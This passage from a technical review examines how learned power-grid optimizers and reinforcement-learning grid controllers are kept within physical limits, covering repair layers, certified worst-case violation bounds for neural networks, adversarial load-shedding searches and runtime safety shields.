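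The hard part is finding a safe point for every situation. The three researchers derived a formula, linear in demand and available solar power, and proved that its output meets all limits anywhere within a stated range of inputs. They tested the method by controlling solar panels on local distribution grids with 33 and 129 buses. A penalty-trained network alone produced valid settings in 87% and 69% of cases, respectively. Adding the repair raised this to 100% on both grids and took an average of 3.2 and 7.1 milliseconds. Solver-based projection was just as reliable but took 89 and 159 milliseconds. The derivation uses equations for tree-shaped grids, so it doesn't apply directly to transmission grids, whose lines form loops.

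### What an exact repair leaves to the proposer

In Liu and colleagues' heavy-load test, repair brought even very bad proposals within limits. Before repair, the penalty-trained DC network's slack generator was on average about 2,800 megawatts outside its range, and the worst line carried more than three times its rating. Projection removed every violation and still took only about 7 milliseconds. Because the predictions were bad, the repaired solutions cost 3.8% more than the optimum, compared with 0.09% more under normal conditions. The AC recovery method also met every limit, in about 600 milliseconds and at the reference cost.

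These were the only two methods that kept violations low, but the comparison is somewhat uneven because the repairs used the new grid limits, while the networks were trained on the old ones. Liu and colleagues therefore caution against crediting the result entirely to the predictors. In the AC case, the predictor deserves almost no credit, since the solver replaced its answer every time.

If the repair is exact, the proposer affects cost and speed but cannot break the modeled limits, however hard it has been optimized. The safety comes from the solver and the constraints engineers gave it. Exact projection would also remove the apparent savings of the reinforcement-learning policy whose cost was below the optimum. The proposer could still waste money or favor particular power plants within the limits.

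This argument no longer holds if the repair can fail and the system then uses the original proposal. Some solvers succeed or fail depending on where they start. If the proposal sets the starting point, it can bypass the limits by making the solver fail, and training that rewards low objective values could find such proposals.

Training can also make repairs smaller. Chen and colleagues train the network to minimize the distance between its proposal and the repaired version. On the 9,241-bus grid, its real-power settings ended up an average of 0.00003 per unit from the nearest dispatch that met all limits. But when the researchers replaced the repair with a plain power-flow calculation, the worst generator in each case exceeded its reactive-power limit by an average of 0.66 per unit, or about 66 megavars. They conclude that meeting every limit exactly requires the repair step even after training,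 because the network can't predict the settings perfectly.

### How much of the speed is left

*GENCO* (2026), a paper on a neural solver for grid analysis, calls the trade-off between running time and feasibility a central challenge for such solvers. A network is fast because it replaces a repeated calculation with a single pass, and most repairs bring back some of the repetition. On Chen and colleagues' large grid, a conventional solver took 8 seconds, the network with the full repair took 5 seconds, and the network with only a power-flow calculation took 0.2 seconds.

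Even balancing supply and demand exactly reduces the speedup. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025), networks that predict voltages directly were 6,780 to 60,397 times faster than a conventional solver, but they left small imbalances. Networks followed by a power-flow calculation served all demand but were only 40 to 140 times faster than the solver.

Several methods from 2026 are labeled "hard-constrained" or something similar, but they enforce different constraints. GraphOPF, which Song, Park and colleagues (2026) present in *Physics-Informed Graph Learning Acceleration for Large-Scale AC-OPF with Topology Changes*, guarantees only that the power-flow equations hold. Training discourages violations of the other limits, as in Zhang and colleagues' method.

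| Method | Test grids | Speed-up | Enforced exactly | Violations left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, full repair | 9,241 buses | 1.6× | All limits | None |
| Chen and colleagues, power flow only | 9,241 buses | 40× | Power balance | Reactive power, 0.66 per unit |
| Song and colleagues | 2,312 to 5,658 buses | 45× to 66× | Power balance | Up to 3.9% of generators over a reactive-power limit |
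| Zhang and colleagues | 118 and 189 buses | 730× and 1,244× | Power balance | Fewer than 0.01 broken limits per case |
| Zhu, Xu and Sun | 33 and 129 buses | 28× and 22×, against solver-based projection | All limits | None |

Only two of the methods in this table enforce every limit. One has a speed-up of 1.6, and the other covers small, tree-shaped grids. Zhang and colleagues' method came close to full feasibility on the two grids in the table but broke about 2.2 limits per case on the 89-bus grid.

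The speed-ups also depend on the solver used for comparison. Song and colleagues report a speed-up of up to 66 times over Ipopt, a widely used solver that ran on an ordinary processor. GraphOPF was only 3 to 8 times faster than an optimizer that ran on the same graphics processor, and about twice as fast on the real Korean grid. The reported satisfaction rates count grid components, not whole cases. On the Korean grid, 99.83% of generators stayed within their real-power limits, but with roughly 180 generators, that is about one violation in every three cases.

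Song and colleagues reply that conventional solvers often fail to find a solution. When they replayed one day of Korean grid operation, the conventional solver failed to converge in 5 of 23 hourly snapshots. GraphOPF returned an answer in those five, and at least 99.7% of components were within each type of limit. Such an answer may be useful to an operator with nothing better, but it isn't a valid dispatch, and a solver-based repair may fail in the same hours.

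The remaining speed is most useful for decisions that need many solves, such as line switching. A system can rank the options with the fast, slightly infeasible version and fully repair only the one it intends to use. By Chen and colleagues' timings, comparing 1,000 options would take more than two hours with the conventional solver, but under three and a half minutes with the fast version and one full repair. If the top option has no valid repair, the system can try to repair the next one in another 5 seconds.

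## Proving how badly a network can fail

A repair takes time at every decision. Certification does the work before the network is used. Engineers compute a ceiling on how far the network can exceed a limit for any input in a stated range. If the ceiling is zero, that limit needs no repair. A small ceiling is also useful. For example, if a network provably never exceeds a line's stated limit by more than 5 megawatts, it is safe on a line that can carry 5 megawatts more than that limit.

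Let $X$ be the range of demands, $f(x)$ the network's answer to demand $x$, and $\nu_c(f(x))$ the amount by which this answer breaks limit $c$, or zero if it doesn't. The worst-case violation is

$$\nu^\star=\max_{x\in X}\ \max_c\ \nu_c(f(x)).$$

Tests can only give a lower bound on the worst-case violation. If the largest violation in a test set is 3 megawatts, the worst case is at least 3 megawatts and may be far higher. A proof gives an upper bound on the violation for every demand in $X$.

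### Why random tests miss the worst case

If a grid has 99 equally large loads, each varying independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum, total demand averages 80% of its maximum. High and low loads mostly cancel out, so the standard deviation of the total is only about 1.2 percentage points, and roughly one random sample in 100,000 has a total above 85%. A test set of ordinary size therefore contains nothing close to a day on which every load is at its maximum, even though the stated range allows such a day.

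More specific patterns are rarer still. If a violation occurs only when 21 particular loads are all in the top tenth of their ranges, a random sample finds it with probability $10^{-21}$. An optimization solver can search directly for the demand that makes the violation largest, instead of relying on random samples.

### Exact answers from a mixed-integer program

Most of the certified networks consist of ReLU neurons (short for rectified linear unit). Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs to get a number $z$ and outputs $h=\max(0,z)$. The adding is linear, so a solver handles it easily, and the difficulty is the switch at zero. Suppose that $z$ always lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$. A variable $b$ that can only be 0 or 1 then describes the switch exactly:

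$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le u\,b,\qquad h\le z-l\,(1-b).$$

If $b=0$, the first and third conditions force $h$ to be 0, and the second then holds only when $z$ isn't positive. If $b=1$, the second and fourth conditions force $h=z$, and the first then holds only when $z$ isn't negative. Engineers write these conditions for every neuron, add the grid's equations, and use a solver to find the demand with the largest violation. This problem is a mixed-integer program, meaning that some of its variables must be whole numbers.

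A network with 150 neurons has $2^{150}$ on-off patterns, or about $10^{45}$, far too many to try one by one. The solver instead uses a procedure called branch-and-bound, which lets some switches take values between 0 and 1. This enlarges the set of allowed answers, so the maximum of the easier problem is an upper bound on the violation for a whole group of patterns. If that bound is lower than a violation the solver has already found, the solver discards the group. Otherwise, it sets one more switch to 0 or 1 and repeats the calculation for each case. When the highest remaining bound equals the largest violation found, that violation is the exact maximum, and the solver has also found the demand that causes it.

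In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) introduced the calculation for networks that predict DC-OPF solutions. They used seven grids with 9 to 300 buses and let each load vary between 60% and 100% of its maximum. For each grid they trained five networks with 150 neurons each, averaged the results, and compared the largest violation among 100,000 samples with the solver's worst case.

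On the 118-bus grid, the worst generator in a test case was on average 8 megawatts outside its limits. The largest violation in all the samples was 149 megawatts, while the solver's worst case was 998 megawatts, nearly a quarter of the grid's maximum load. For line overloads on the same grid, the largest sampled violation was 15.6 megawatts and the solver's worst case was 510.8, almost 33 times as much. Across all the grids, the solver's worst cases were on average 6.7 times the sampled ones. The slack generator often had the worst violation.

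On the 57-bus grid, the calculation showed that no demand in the range would overload any line. It took only about five minutes per network on a laptop. Proving how far a network's cost can be from the optimum was harder, because the program must also include the conditions for an optimal dispatch. On the 162-bus and 300-bus grids, that version didn't finish within three hours.

To save time, Venzke and colleagues took a shortcut that weakens these proofs. They fixed the switch of every neuron that was always on or always off in the samples, which was more than half of the neurons on average. An untested demand could still flip such a neuron, and the program could then exclude that demand or compute the wrong result for it. Unless a separate calculation rules out the flip, the true worst case could be higher than reported.

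The worst inputs lay at the edge of the load range, which suggests training the network on a wide range of demand and using it only on a narrower one. For three of the grids, trimming the range from 60–100% to 68–92% cut every worst-case figure by more than 80%.

Better training can also lower the worst case, though it sometimes worsens average performance. In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021) added optimality residuals to the loss. The worst-case generator violation fell from 365 to 133 megawatts on a 39-bus grid and from 572 to 209 megawatts on a 118-bus grid. But on the 118-bus grid, the average generator violation in unseen cases rose from 0.66 to 3.01 megawatts. They had chosen the loss weights that gave the lowest worst case, so a worse average isn't surprising.

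### Faster bounds that may be too high

A mixed-integer program often becomes intractable when it includes the products of variables in the full AC equations, and every extra neuron adds another binary variable. Tools for larger problems therefore start with an upper bound on the network's worst failure, which may be too high, and tighten it if time allows.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest such method, pushes a range of values through the network one step at a time. Suppose two neurons each compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and the network outputs their difference, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which is always 0. For $x$ in $[-1,1]$, each neuron's output lies in $[0,1]$. Interval arithmetic subtracts these ranges as if the neurons could vary independently, even though their outputs are always equal, and returns $[-1,1]$. This range is valid because it contains 0, but it is too wide to prove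 that the output stays below 0.1, for example.

Linear bound propagation gives a tighter range by keeping $x$ in the calculation. CROWN, a widely used version, encloses each neuron between two straight lines. On $[-1,1]$ they are

$$\alpha x\ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(x)\ \le\ \tfrac12(x+1),$$

where $\alpha$ can be any number from 0 to 1. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$, the difference between the two neurons is at most $\tfrac12(x+1)-\tfrac12x=\tfrac12$, and by the same reasoning at least $-\tfrac12$. The range is now $[-0.5,0.5]$, half as wide as before. The choice of slope matters: with $\alpha=0$ or $\alpha=1$, the result is $[-1,1]$ again. A refinement called alpha-CROWN therefore searches for good slopes.

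Branch-and-bound removes the rest of the error in this example. If the tool splits the range at 0, both neurons output exactly 0 on the left half and exactly $x$ on the right half. The lines then match the neurons exactly, so the difference is 0 on both halves.

In a full network, the calculation runs backward from the output. It replaces each neuron with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the weight attached to it, until only a linear function of the inputs remains. The extreme values of this function are easy to find because they occur when each input is at one end of its range. According to Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, one pass takes about as long as one gradient calculation in training, and a graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of pieces of the input range at once.

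Every split turns one problem into two, however, so checking a large network can require far more pieces than any computer can handle. If the tool runs out of time, it returns "unknown", which means it has found neither a proof nor a counterexample.

Alpha-beta-CROWN, which combines these techniques, won the 2026 edition of the field's annual competition. But *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still describes neural-network verification as an open problem. The competition's AC-OPF task is also narrower than a guarantee for a whole operating range, because it tests whether small changes to one demand pattern with a known valid dispatch can push violations above a threshold.

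### Ceilings for AC networks

The most extensive AC results come from *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, first posted in October 2025. The researchers studied grids with 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses and varied loads from 60% to 100% of nominal. For each grid, they trained networks on 40,000 examples and tested them on 5,000 others.

They compared two designs. A power network predicts generator power and voltage and leaves the rest to an iterative power-flow calculation. Bound propagation can't pass through that calculation, so the researchers could certify only the network's direct outputs, not line flows or reactive power. A voltage network predicts the voltage at every bus, and fixed formulas turn the voltages into currents, flows and generator outputs. Bound propagation can follow those formulas and give an upper bound on violations of every generator, voltage and line limit.

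The team trained each design with and without a worst-case penalty. Both versions also penalized violations in the training examples. To calculate the worst-case penalty, the team used CROWN during training to compute a ceiling for each component over the whole load range, then added the average of those ceilings to the loss. This lengthened training for the 793-bus voltage network from about 20 to 28 hours.

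After training, the researchers used alpha-beta-CROWN to find the lowest ceiling on violations they could prove. The tool can only confirm or refute a proposed ceiling, so they used binary search. For example, if it proved that violations never exceed 4 per unit, they tried 2, and if that failed, they tried 3. Attempts often failed only because time ran out. Each search stopped after 100 seconds on the two smaller grids and 300 seconds on the two larger ones.

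For the voltage networks, the largest voltage violations, in per unit, were:

| Grid | Tests, no worst-case penalty | Tests, with penalty | Proved ceiling, no penalty | Proved ceiling, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.13 |
| 118 buses | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.32 | 0.38 |
| 300 buses | 0.13 | 0.08 | 2.73 | 0.37 |
| 793 buses | 0.01 | 0.05 | 53.0 | 0.35 |

The voltage violation of 53 per unit, more than 50 times the normal voltage, is an upper bound from a loose calculation that stopped before it had finished. Nobody observed a violation that large. The upper bound for real power in the same network was 3,820 per unit. On the usual 100-megawatt base, that is 382,000 megawatts from a single generator, on a grid whose total nominal load is about 13,200 megawatts. The largest real-power violation in the tests was 0.75 per unit.

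The looseness also shows when the load range shrinks. Narrowing the range brought nearly all the power networks' ceilings close to zero, but the voltage networks still had large ceilings even in very small ranges, where a network's answers can hardly vary. The researchers attribute this to the nonlinear formulas that turn voltages into the other quantities. They calculate that the formulas can also turn a voltage error of 0.01 per unit into a current error of about 50 on a line with very low impedance.

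Training with the worst-case penalty lowered the certified limit on voltage violations for the 793-bus system from 53.0 to 0.35, but the largest violation found in tests rose from 0.01 to 0.05. The true worst case therefore lies between 0.01 and 53.0 without the penalty and between 0.05 and 0.35 with it. These ranges overlap, so they don't show which network has the lower true worst case. The same is true of every other limit the team certified for the voltage networks, so the penalty may have made the networks safer or may mainly have made them easier to analyze.

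A lower ceiling is still valuable to an operator, who can rely only on what someone has proved. The ceiling reached zero for line flows in the 57-bus voltage network and for generator voltages in the 118-bus power network. But transmission voltages usually have to stay within about 10% of their base value, so a ceiling that allows a violation of 0.35 per unit is much too high to rule out danger. The researchers say this figure might need to come down further before widespread use.

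Training against a proved ceiling is a form of hard optimization, and a fairly safe one for the quantities it covers. A network can satisfy an ordinary penalty by doing well on the training examples alone, but a ceiling applies to every demand in the range. Other quantities lack this protection, including the mismatch between supply and demand that a voltage network leaves at individual buses, which the certificates don't limit. On the 793-bus grid, training against the ceiling reduced the average share of real demand that the voltage network matched at individual loads from 89.5% to 84.9%, and the share of reactive demand from 81.7% to 72.0%. But on the 300-bus grid, both shares rose slightly.

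Averaging the ceilings can also mask a few bad components among many good ones. In the penalized 118-bus voltage network, more than 70% of the generators had ceilings below 0.5% of their capacity, but the highest ceiling was nearly 11%.

### Searching for bad cases from below

A search for bad inputs can raise the lower bound on how severe a network's worst failure is. *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues, 2025) does this for a network that chooses which power lines to switch off to reduce wildfire risk. A conventional solver takes more than 15 hours to find the best choice on a 118-bus grid. The network answers almost at once, but a bad choice could cut off customers.

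After the network has chosen, operators can still adjust the generators to keep as many customers supplied as possible. The worst case is therefore a contest between an imagined attacker, who picks the conditions, and a defender, who responds:

$$\max_{\text{conditions}}\ \min_{\text{redispatch}}\ \text{load shed}.$$

The conditions include loads within 25% of their base values, the fire risk of each line, and the weight the network gives to fire risk. A maximization with a minimization inside it is hard to solve directly, so Chevalier and colleagues first replaced the AC equations with looser, convex ones. This gives the defender more options than the real grid allows, so the calculation can understate the load shed but not overstate it. They then replaced the defender's minimization with its dual, a maximization with the same optimum. The attacker's and defender's problems then combine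 into one maximization, and any valid solution gives a lower bound on the worst case, even if the solver has missed a worse one.

The team tested 12 networks on grids with 14, 24 and 118 buses. The search took about 30 seconds even on the largest network, which had almost 10 million parameters. They then rounded the network's outputs to on-off choices and recalculated the load shed with the full AC equations. For all 12 networks, the search found 1.15 to 3.6 times as much load shedding as the worst of 100 random samples.

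For one of the 118-bus networks, the search found a value of 39.13 and sampling found 27.21. If these are in per unit, as they appear to be, the search found about 1,200 megawatts more load shedding than sampling did. The defender's part of the AC calculation could have missed a better response, which would make 39.13 too high. But the looser convex equations gave 38.74 for the same switching choices, so 39.13 is too high by at most about 1%.

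The comparison is weak because it uses only a hundred samples and because the researchers discarded any for which the redispatch calculation found no solution. They describe these failures as numerical artifacts, but the failures arose when the network switched off many lines, so the discarded samples may have included some of the worst ones.

On the 14-bus grid, the search raised most real-power loads to their upper limits and lowered most reactive-power loads to their lower limits. Independent random sampling would almost never produce that combination, which helps explain the search's advantage. Chevalier and colleagues found the result counterintuitive because high reactive demand usually accompanies more load shedding. They tentatively suggest that low reactive demand leads the network to switch off more lines, while high real demand leaves more load to lose.

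The study has no ceiling on the worst case, so the AC search shows that load shedding can be at least this bad but doesn't rule out worse. The Danish team's results have the opposite limitation, because they include ceilings but their only floors come from random tests. With a strong search and a tight proof for the same network, an operator could often reach a decision. The network fails if the floor is above what the operator can tolerate, and passes if the ceiling is below it. If the operator's limit falls between the two, someone has to search harder or prove a tighter ceiling. For example, an operator who can accept a voltage violation of 0.1 per unit can't yet judge the penalized 793-bus network, whose worst case lies between 0.05 and 0.35.

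### When a certificate stops applying

A certificate covers only the inputs in $X$. Before using a certified network, the system should check that every load is within the certified range and switch to a fallback if any load is outside it. This check takes little compute and can prevent failures like those that Afrin and Ardakanian saw in extreme weather.

The grid has to stay the same too. Venzke and colleagues assume a fixed layout of lines, so switching off one line changes the equations behind their proofs. Lowering a line's limit also requires a new calculation.

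The network in the proof also differs subtly from the one on the computer, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. Earlier editions of the verification competition allowed small numerical tolerances when judging counterexamples, so one tool could prove a property while another produced an accepted counterexample to it, as Ladner and colleagues explain. The 2026 rules no longer let such borderline counterexamples overturn a proof, but rounding can still matter when a network's output is extremely close to a limit. Verification tools can also contain bugs. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong result and awards 10 for a correct one.

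A fixed network's certificate holds no matter how many demands an attacker tries, as long as each one lies in $X$. But any change to the weights creates a new network, and the old ceiling doesn't apply to it, even if the new network scores better on every test. Developers who keep optimizing the proposer therefore have to repeat the proof for each version they want to use.

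## Runtime shields around grid-control policies

Operating a grid takes a long sequence of decisions, and each one changes the options for the next. Switching off a line may relieve congestion at noon but leave too little capacity for the evening. Researchers use reinforcement learning to train policies for such tasks. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state of the grid, and a shield checks every action before it takes effect.

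### What a limit on average cost permits

Much of safe reinforcement learning uses no shield. In the standard formulation, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) set out in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, the policy earns a reward $r_t$ at each step and incurs a separate cost $c_t$ for unsafe behavior. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le d.$$

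The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight, and $d$ is the cost limit. Many methods subtract $\lambda c_t$ from the reward and adjust the multiplier $\lambda$ during training, much as is done for learned OPF solvers. Here $\lambda$ can also fall when the policy is safer than the limit requires.

The limit applies to the average cost, so a policy can meet it and still cause rare disasters. Suppose the cost is a line's overload in megawatts, and the limit allows an average of 0.5. A policy that always overloads the line by 0.5 megawatts meets the limit and does little harm. A policy that overloads the line by 500 megawatts for one hour in 1,000, and otherwise keeps it within its rating, has the same average but causes a severe overload about nine times a year.

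Optimization makes this worse. If overloading a line saves money, the best policy under the constraint overloads lines as much as the limit allows, at the times when doing so saves the most. Those are likely to be hours of heavy congestion, when the grid has the least slack. Discounting also favors policies that postpone overloads. With $\gamma=0.99$ and five-minute steps, an overload 500 steps ahead, which is less than two days away, counts for less than 1% of an immediate one.

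Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, also point out the difficulty that as violations become rarer, there is less training signal about how to avoid them. The paper compares methods on four simulated robot-navigation tasks. On one task, the well-known constrained policy optimization method had a violation rate of 50% over the last tenth of training, and a method that adjusts $\lambda$ had a rate of 47%.

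Their own method learns a score for future danger. In the simplest version, a state scores $\gamma^N$ if the policy first breaks a limit $N$ steps later, and 0 if it never does. The policy therefore gets a warning before it breaks a limit. This cut the violation rate to 4.9% on that task and to 0.3–4.5% on the others. Training alone also left violations on power grids, in the solar-panel controllers that Zhu, Xu and Sun tested.

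A stricter requirement is that no step may break a limit. Kushwaha and colleagues note that such hard constraints are difficult to learn, so developers often enforce them outside the policy, with a safety filter or shield.

### Building a shield

To build a shield, engineers start with the set $S_0$ of all states in which every limit holds. They remove each state from which no action is certain to keep the system inside the set. This can leave other states without a safe action, so they repeat the step:

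$$S_{k+1}=\{x\in S_k:\ \text{some action } a \text{ gives } f(x,a,w)\in S_k \text{ for every } w\in W\}.$$

Here $f(x,a,w)$ is the state that follows when the system takes action $a$ in state $x$ under disturbance $w$, such as a jump in demand. $W$ contains every disturbance that the model allows. If there are finitely many states, the process must end, because every round before the last removes at least one state. Control engineers call the final set, $S^\star$, a controlled invariant set. The shield accepts an action only if the next state lies in $S^\star$ for every disturbance in $W$.

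The guarantee follows by induction. Every state in $S^\star$ has at least one acceptable action, and every acceptable action leads to another state in $S^\star$. A system that starts in $S^\star$ therefore stays within its limits indefinitely, whatever the policy proposes, as long as the model is right.

Alshiekh and colleagues treat the calculation as a game between the system and its environment. The environment wins if it can force the system into an unsafe state, and $S^\star$ contains the states from which the system can always prevent this. They also prove that their shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if, in the model, no choice of later actions could rule out a violation. The game for their water tank has 602 states, and the software built the shield in less than a second.

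### Why one step of lookahead is not enough

A small example shows why the repetition matters. A town draws either 90 or 110 megawatts, and demand can change every hour. A line with a 100-megawatt limit and a local 20-megawatt plant supply the town. The plant runs for one more hour after an order to shut down and takes an hour to restart. The system is "ready" if the plant can run in the coming hour, "exposed" if the plant can't but the line is still within its limit, and "overloaded" if the line has exceeded its limit.

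| State | Action | Next state if demand is 90 | Next state if demand is 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | Keep running | Ready | Ready |
| Ready | Shut down | Exposed | Exposed |
| Exposed | Restart | Ready | Overloaded |
| Exposed | Stay off | Exposed | Overloaded |

A checker that looks one step ahead accepts the shutdown, because the line stays within its limit for the coming hour at either level of demand. An hour later, both available actions can end in an overload, so the checker has no safe action to accept. A policy rewarded for saving fuel would learn to shut the plant down at the first opportunity.

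The recursion avoids this. It starts with $S_0=\{\text{ready},\text{exposed}\}$. The first round removes "exposed", since neither action is safe there at both levels of demand. The second round changes nothing, because keeping the plant running always leads back to "ready". The shield therefore blocks the shutdown.

Having a shield look further ahead helps only if its horizon reaches the danger. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) compares different horizons in five simulated tasks. In one task, a program picks one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. The more rewarding road carries a risk of slipping into an unsafe state. With horizons of 6 to 75 steps, 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, the same share as without a shield. With horizons of 100 steps or more, no episodes were unsafe, but the average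 reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

In a second task, steering near a gravity well, the unsafe share fell gradually from 47.1% with a 6-step horizon to 1.5% with a 200-step horizon, while the reward fell from 24.61 to 1.24. In the other three tasks, the horizon made little difference to safety.

A shield for the arcade game Pac-Man had a similar limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) tested a shield with a ten-step horizon on a player that was learning the game. In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts in a larger maze, the share rose only from 1% to 7%. With four ghosts in the largest maze, the player never won, with or without the shield. Ten steps were too few to keep the ghosts from surrounding the player, although the shield still improved the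 average score.

Short horizons are attractive because the full calculation grows quickly. Jansen and colleagues' safety model of a Pac-Man maze had about $10^{12}$ states even after they left out everything irrelevant to safety. A grid with 59 lines has $2^{59}$ on-off patterns, or about $6\times10^{17}$, not counting variations in demand.

Control barrier functions can avoid listing the states. Engineers choose a function $h(x)$ that is negative whenever a limit is broken, and accept an action only if

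$$h(x_{t+1})\ge(1-\alpha)\,h(x_t),\qquad 0<\alpha\le1.$$

If $h$ starts at or above zero, it stays at or above zero. Suppose $h$ is a line's spare capacity as a share of its rating, and $\alpha=0.2$. A line loaded to 50% may then rise to 60% in the next step, but a line at 90% may rise only to 92%. With $\alpha=1$, the rule is just a one-step check.

The hard part is finding a function for which every state with $h\ge0$ has an acceptable action. Spare capacity doesn't qualify in the power-plant example, because the line in the exposed state still has some but no action is sure to preserve it.

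### Shields that tolerate some risk

If $W$ contains every conceivable disturbance, $S^\star$ may be empty. A probabilistic shield instead accepts an action if its risk is below a threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes the usual calculation, in which an action's risk is the probability of a violation if the system takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The paper's software can also treat chance events as moves by an opponent, which restores the worst-case guarantee.

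The assumption about later behavior is optimistic because the policy, not the shield, makes most of the later choices. Jansen and colleagues warn that a sequence of bad choices can make a violation very likely even if the shield has approved each one. Suppose demand in the power-plant example has a 1% chance of reaching 110 megawatts in any hour, and the shield's threshold is 5%. In the exposed state, staying off for one more hour and then restarting carries a risk of about 2%, so the shield accepts "stay off". The state is the same an hour later, so the shield accepts again. A policy that saves fuel this way for 100 hours has a 63% chance of overloading the line.

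The shield that Brorholt and colleagues use also has this weakness, since it doesn't account for the risk that the system has already run. A shield could keep a running total of that risk and block actions that add to it once the total reaches a limit, but its calculation would then have to include the total as part of the state.

Jansen and colleagues compare each action with the safest one available rather than with a fixed threshold. At one setting, the shield accepts any action with up to twice the lowest risk. This blocks the plant's shutdown, because keeping the plant running carries no risk. But if the safest action has a 40% risk, the shield accepts one with an 80% risk.

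### Shields that adapt during learning

All these calculations need a model of the system, and some methods estimate one while the policy is learning. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) replaces the condition "for every disturbance" with a probabilistic one. A state stays in the set if some policy can keep the system inside the set for $N$ steps with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. The method estimates this probability from data, using statistical bounds that err on the side of removing too many states.

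Hashimoto and colleagues' bounds apply to a set chosen in advance. If the software uses the same data to search for a set and then keeps updating the shield, the bounds no longer amount to a proof, and they call that version a practical template. A search over many candidate sets can return one that looks safe only because of errors in the data.

Brorholt and colleagues start with a list of possible transitions but no probabilities. They count how often each transition occurs during training and recompute the shield every 1,000 episodes. At first, nearly every action can look too risky, and a shield that blocked them all would prevent the program from collecting the data needed to correct the shield. The program therefore takes a random action, unchecked by the shield, in 5% of steps. This improves the shield over time but makes training somewhat less safe.

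When no action meets the threshold, their shield allows the safest action and any others within one percentage point of it. In a task about avoiding aircraft collisions, the shield used this fallback most of the time. The final policy had an unsafe outcome in 8.3% of episodes, although the threshold was 5%. One cause was that the shield had too little data on potentially safer routes, so it kept the aircraft on an imperfect early one.

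*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) describes a shield that adapts while keeping its worst-case safety proof. The system contains a neural network $f$, a simple controller $g$, and a set of states $\phi$ in which $g$ is provably safe. It uses $f$'s action if every possible next state lies in $\phi$, and $g$'s action otherwise. Periodically, the software trains a new simple controller to imitate the combined system and proves it safe before using it. It never has to verify the network. The proof relies on known worst-case bounds on how the environment behaves, and someone has to supply the first safe controller.

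### A shield on a simulated transmission grid

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested one-step shields in Grid2Op, a simulator in which a policy operates a transmission grid step by step. Episodes last up to 200 steps and end early if the grid collapses. Before each action, the shield simulates one step and vetoes the action if any line would exceed the permitted loading. A loading of 1 means the line is at its thermal limit.

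Malik trained the policies on a 14-bus grid and compared a flat policy, which chooses actions directly, with a hierarchical one, in which the learned part chooses an abstract change to the grid and a lower layer carries it out. One test forced a line out of service. Another ran the policies on a larger grid with 59 lines, without retraining. The table gives averages per episode.

| Test | Policy | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Vetoes |
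|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced outage, 14 buses | Flat, no shield | 50.4 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Forced outage, 14 buses | Flat, shield | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Forced outage, 14 buses | Hierarchical, shield | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid | Flat, no shield | 200.0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Large grid | Shield only | 200.0 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Large grid | Hierarchical, no shield | 200.0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Large grid | Hierarchical, shield | 200.0 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

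After an outage, the shield tripled the flat policy's survival time. But the average peak loading was still 14% above the limit, which contradicts Malik's description of the shield as enforcing safety regardless of how good the policy is. The hierarchical policy stayed well within the limit, and the shield vetoed only about five of its actions across all 20 episodes. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the policy. The outage test didn't include an unshielded hierarchical policy, so we can't tell how much those vetoes mattered.

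On the large grid, every policy survived every episode, including the flat policy without a shield, so the shield had no collapses to prevent. It may have helped the hierarchical policy by reducing peak loading, which averaged 0.98 without the shield and 0.87 with it.

The shield's fallback may explain the loading of 1.14. According to the paper's appendix, the shield replaces a vetoed action with "do nothing", and the only other actions disconnect single lines. Suppose an outage has pushed a line to a loading of 1.10, and the policy proposes a disconnection that would lower it to 1.04. The shield vetoes the disconnection because 1.04 still exceeds its threshold of 0.98, and the line stays at 1.10. The shield makes the outcome worse in this case because its rule checks the proposed action but not the fallback.

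This explanation is an interpretation, because Malik doesn't report what happened after individual vetoes. The main text also describes a different fallback, a search for the safe action closest to the proposal. But the outages alone are unlikely to have caused the overloads, because Malik says all policies faced identical conditions, and the hierarchical policy's average peak was only 0.85.

A better fallback would compare all available actions, including doing nothing, and choose the one with the lowest predicted loading. Pranger and Könighofer use a rule like this in what they call dangerous states, where no action meets the threshold. This rule would have allowed the disconnection in the example. But it can't make a dangerous state safe, so the shield also has to keep the system out of such states.

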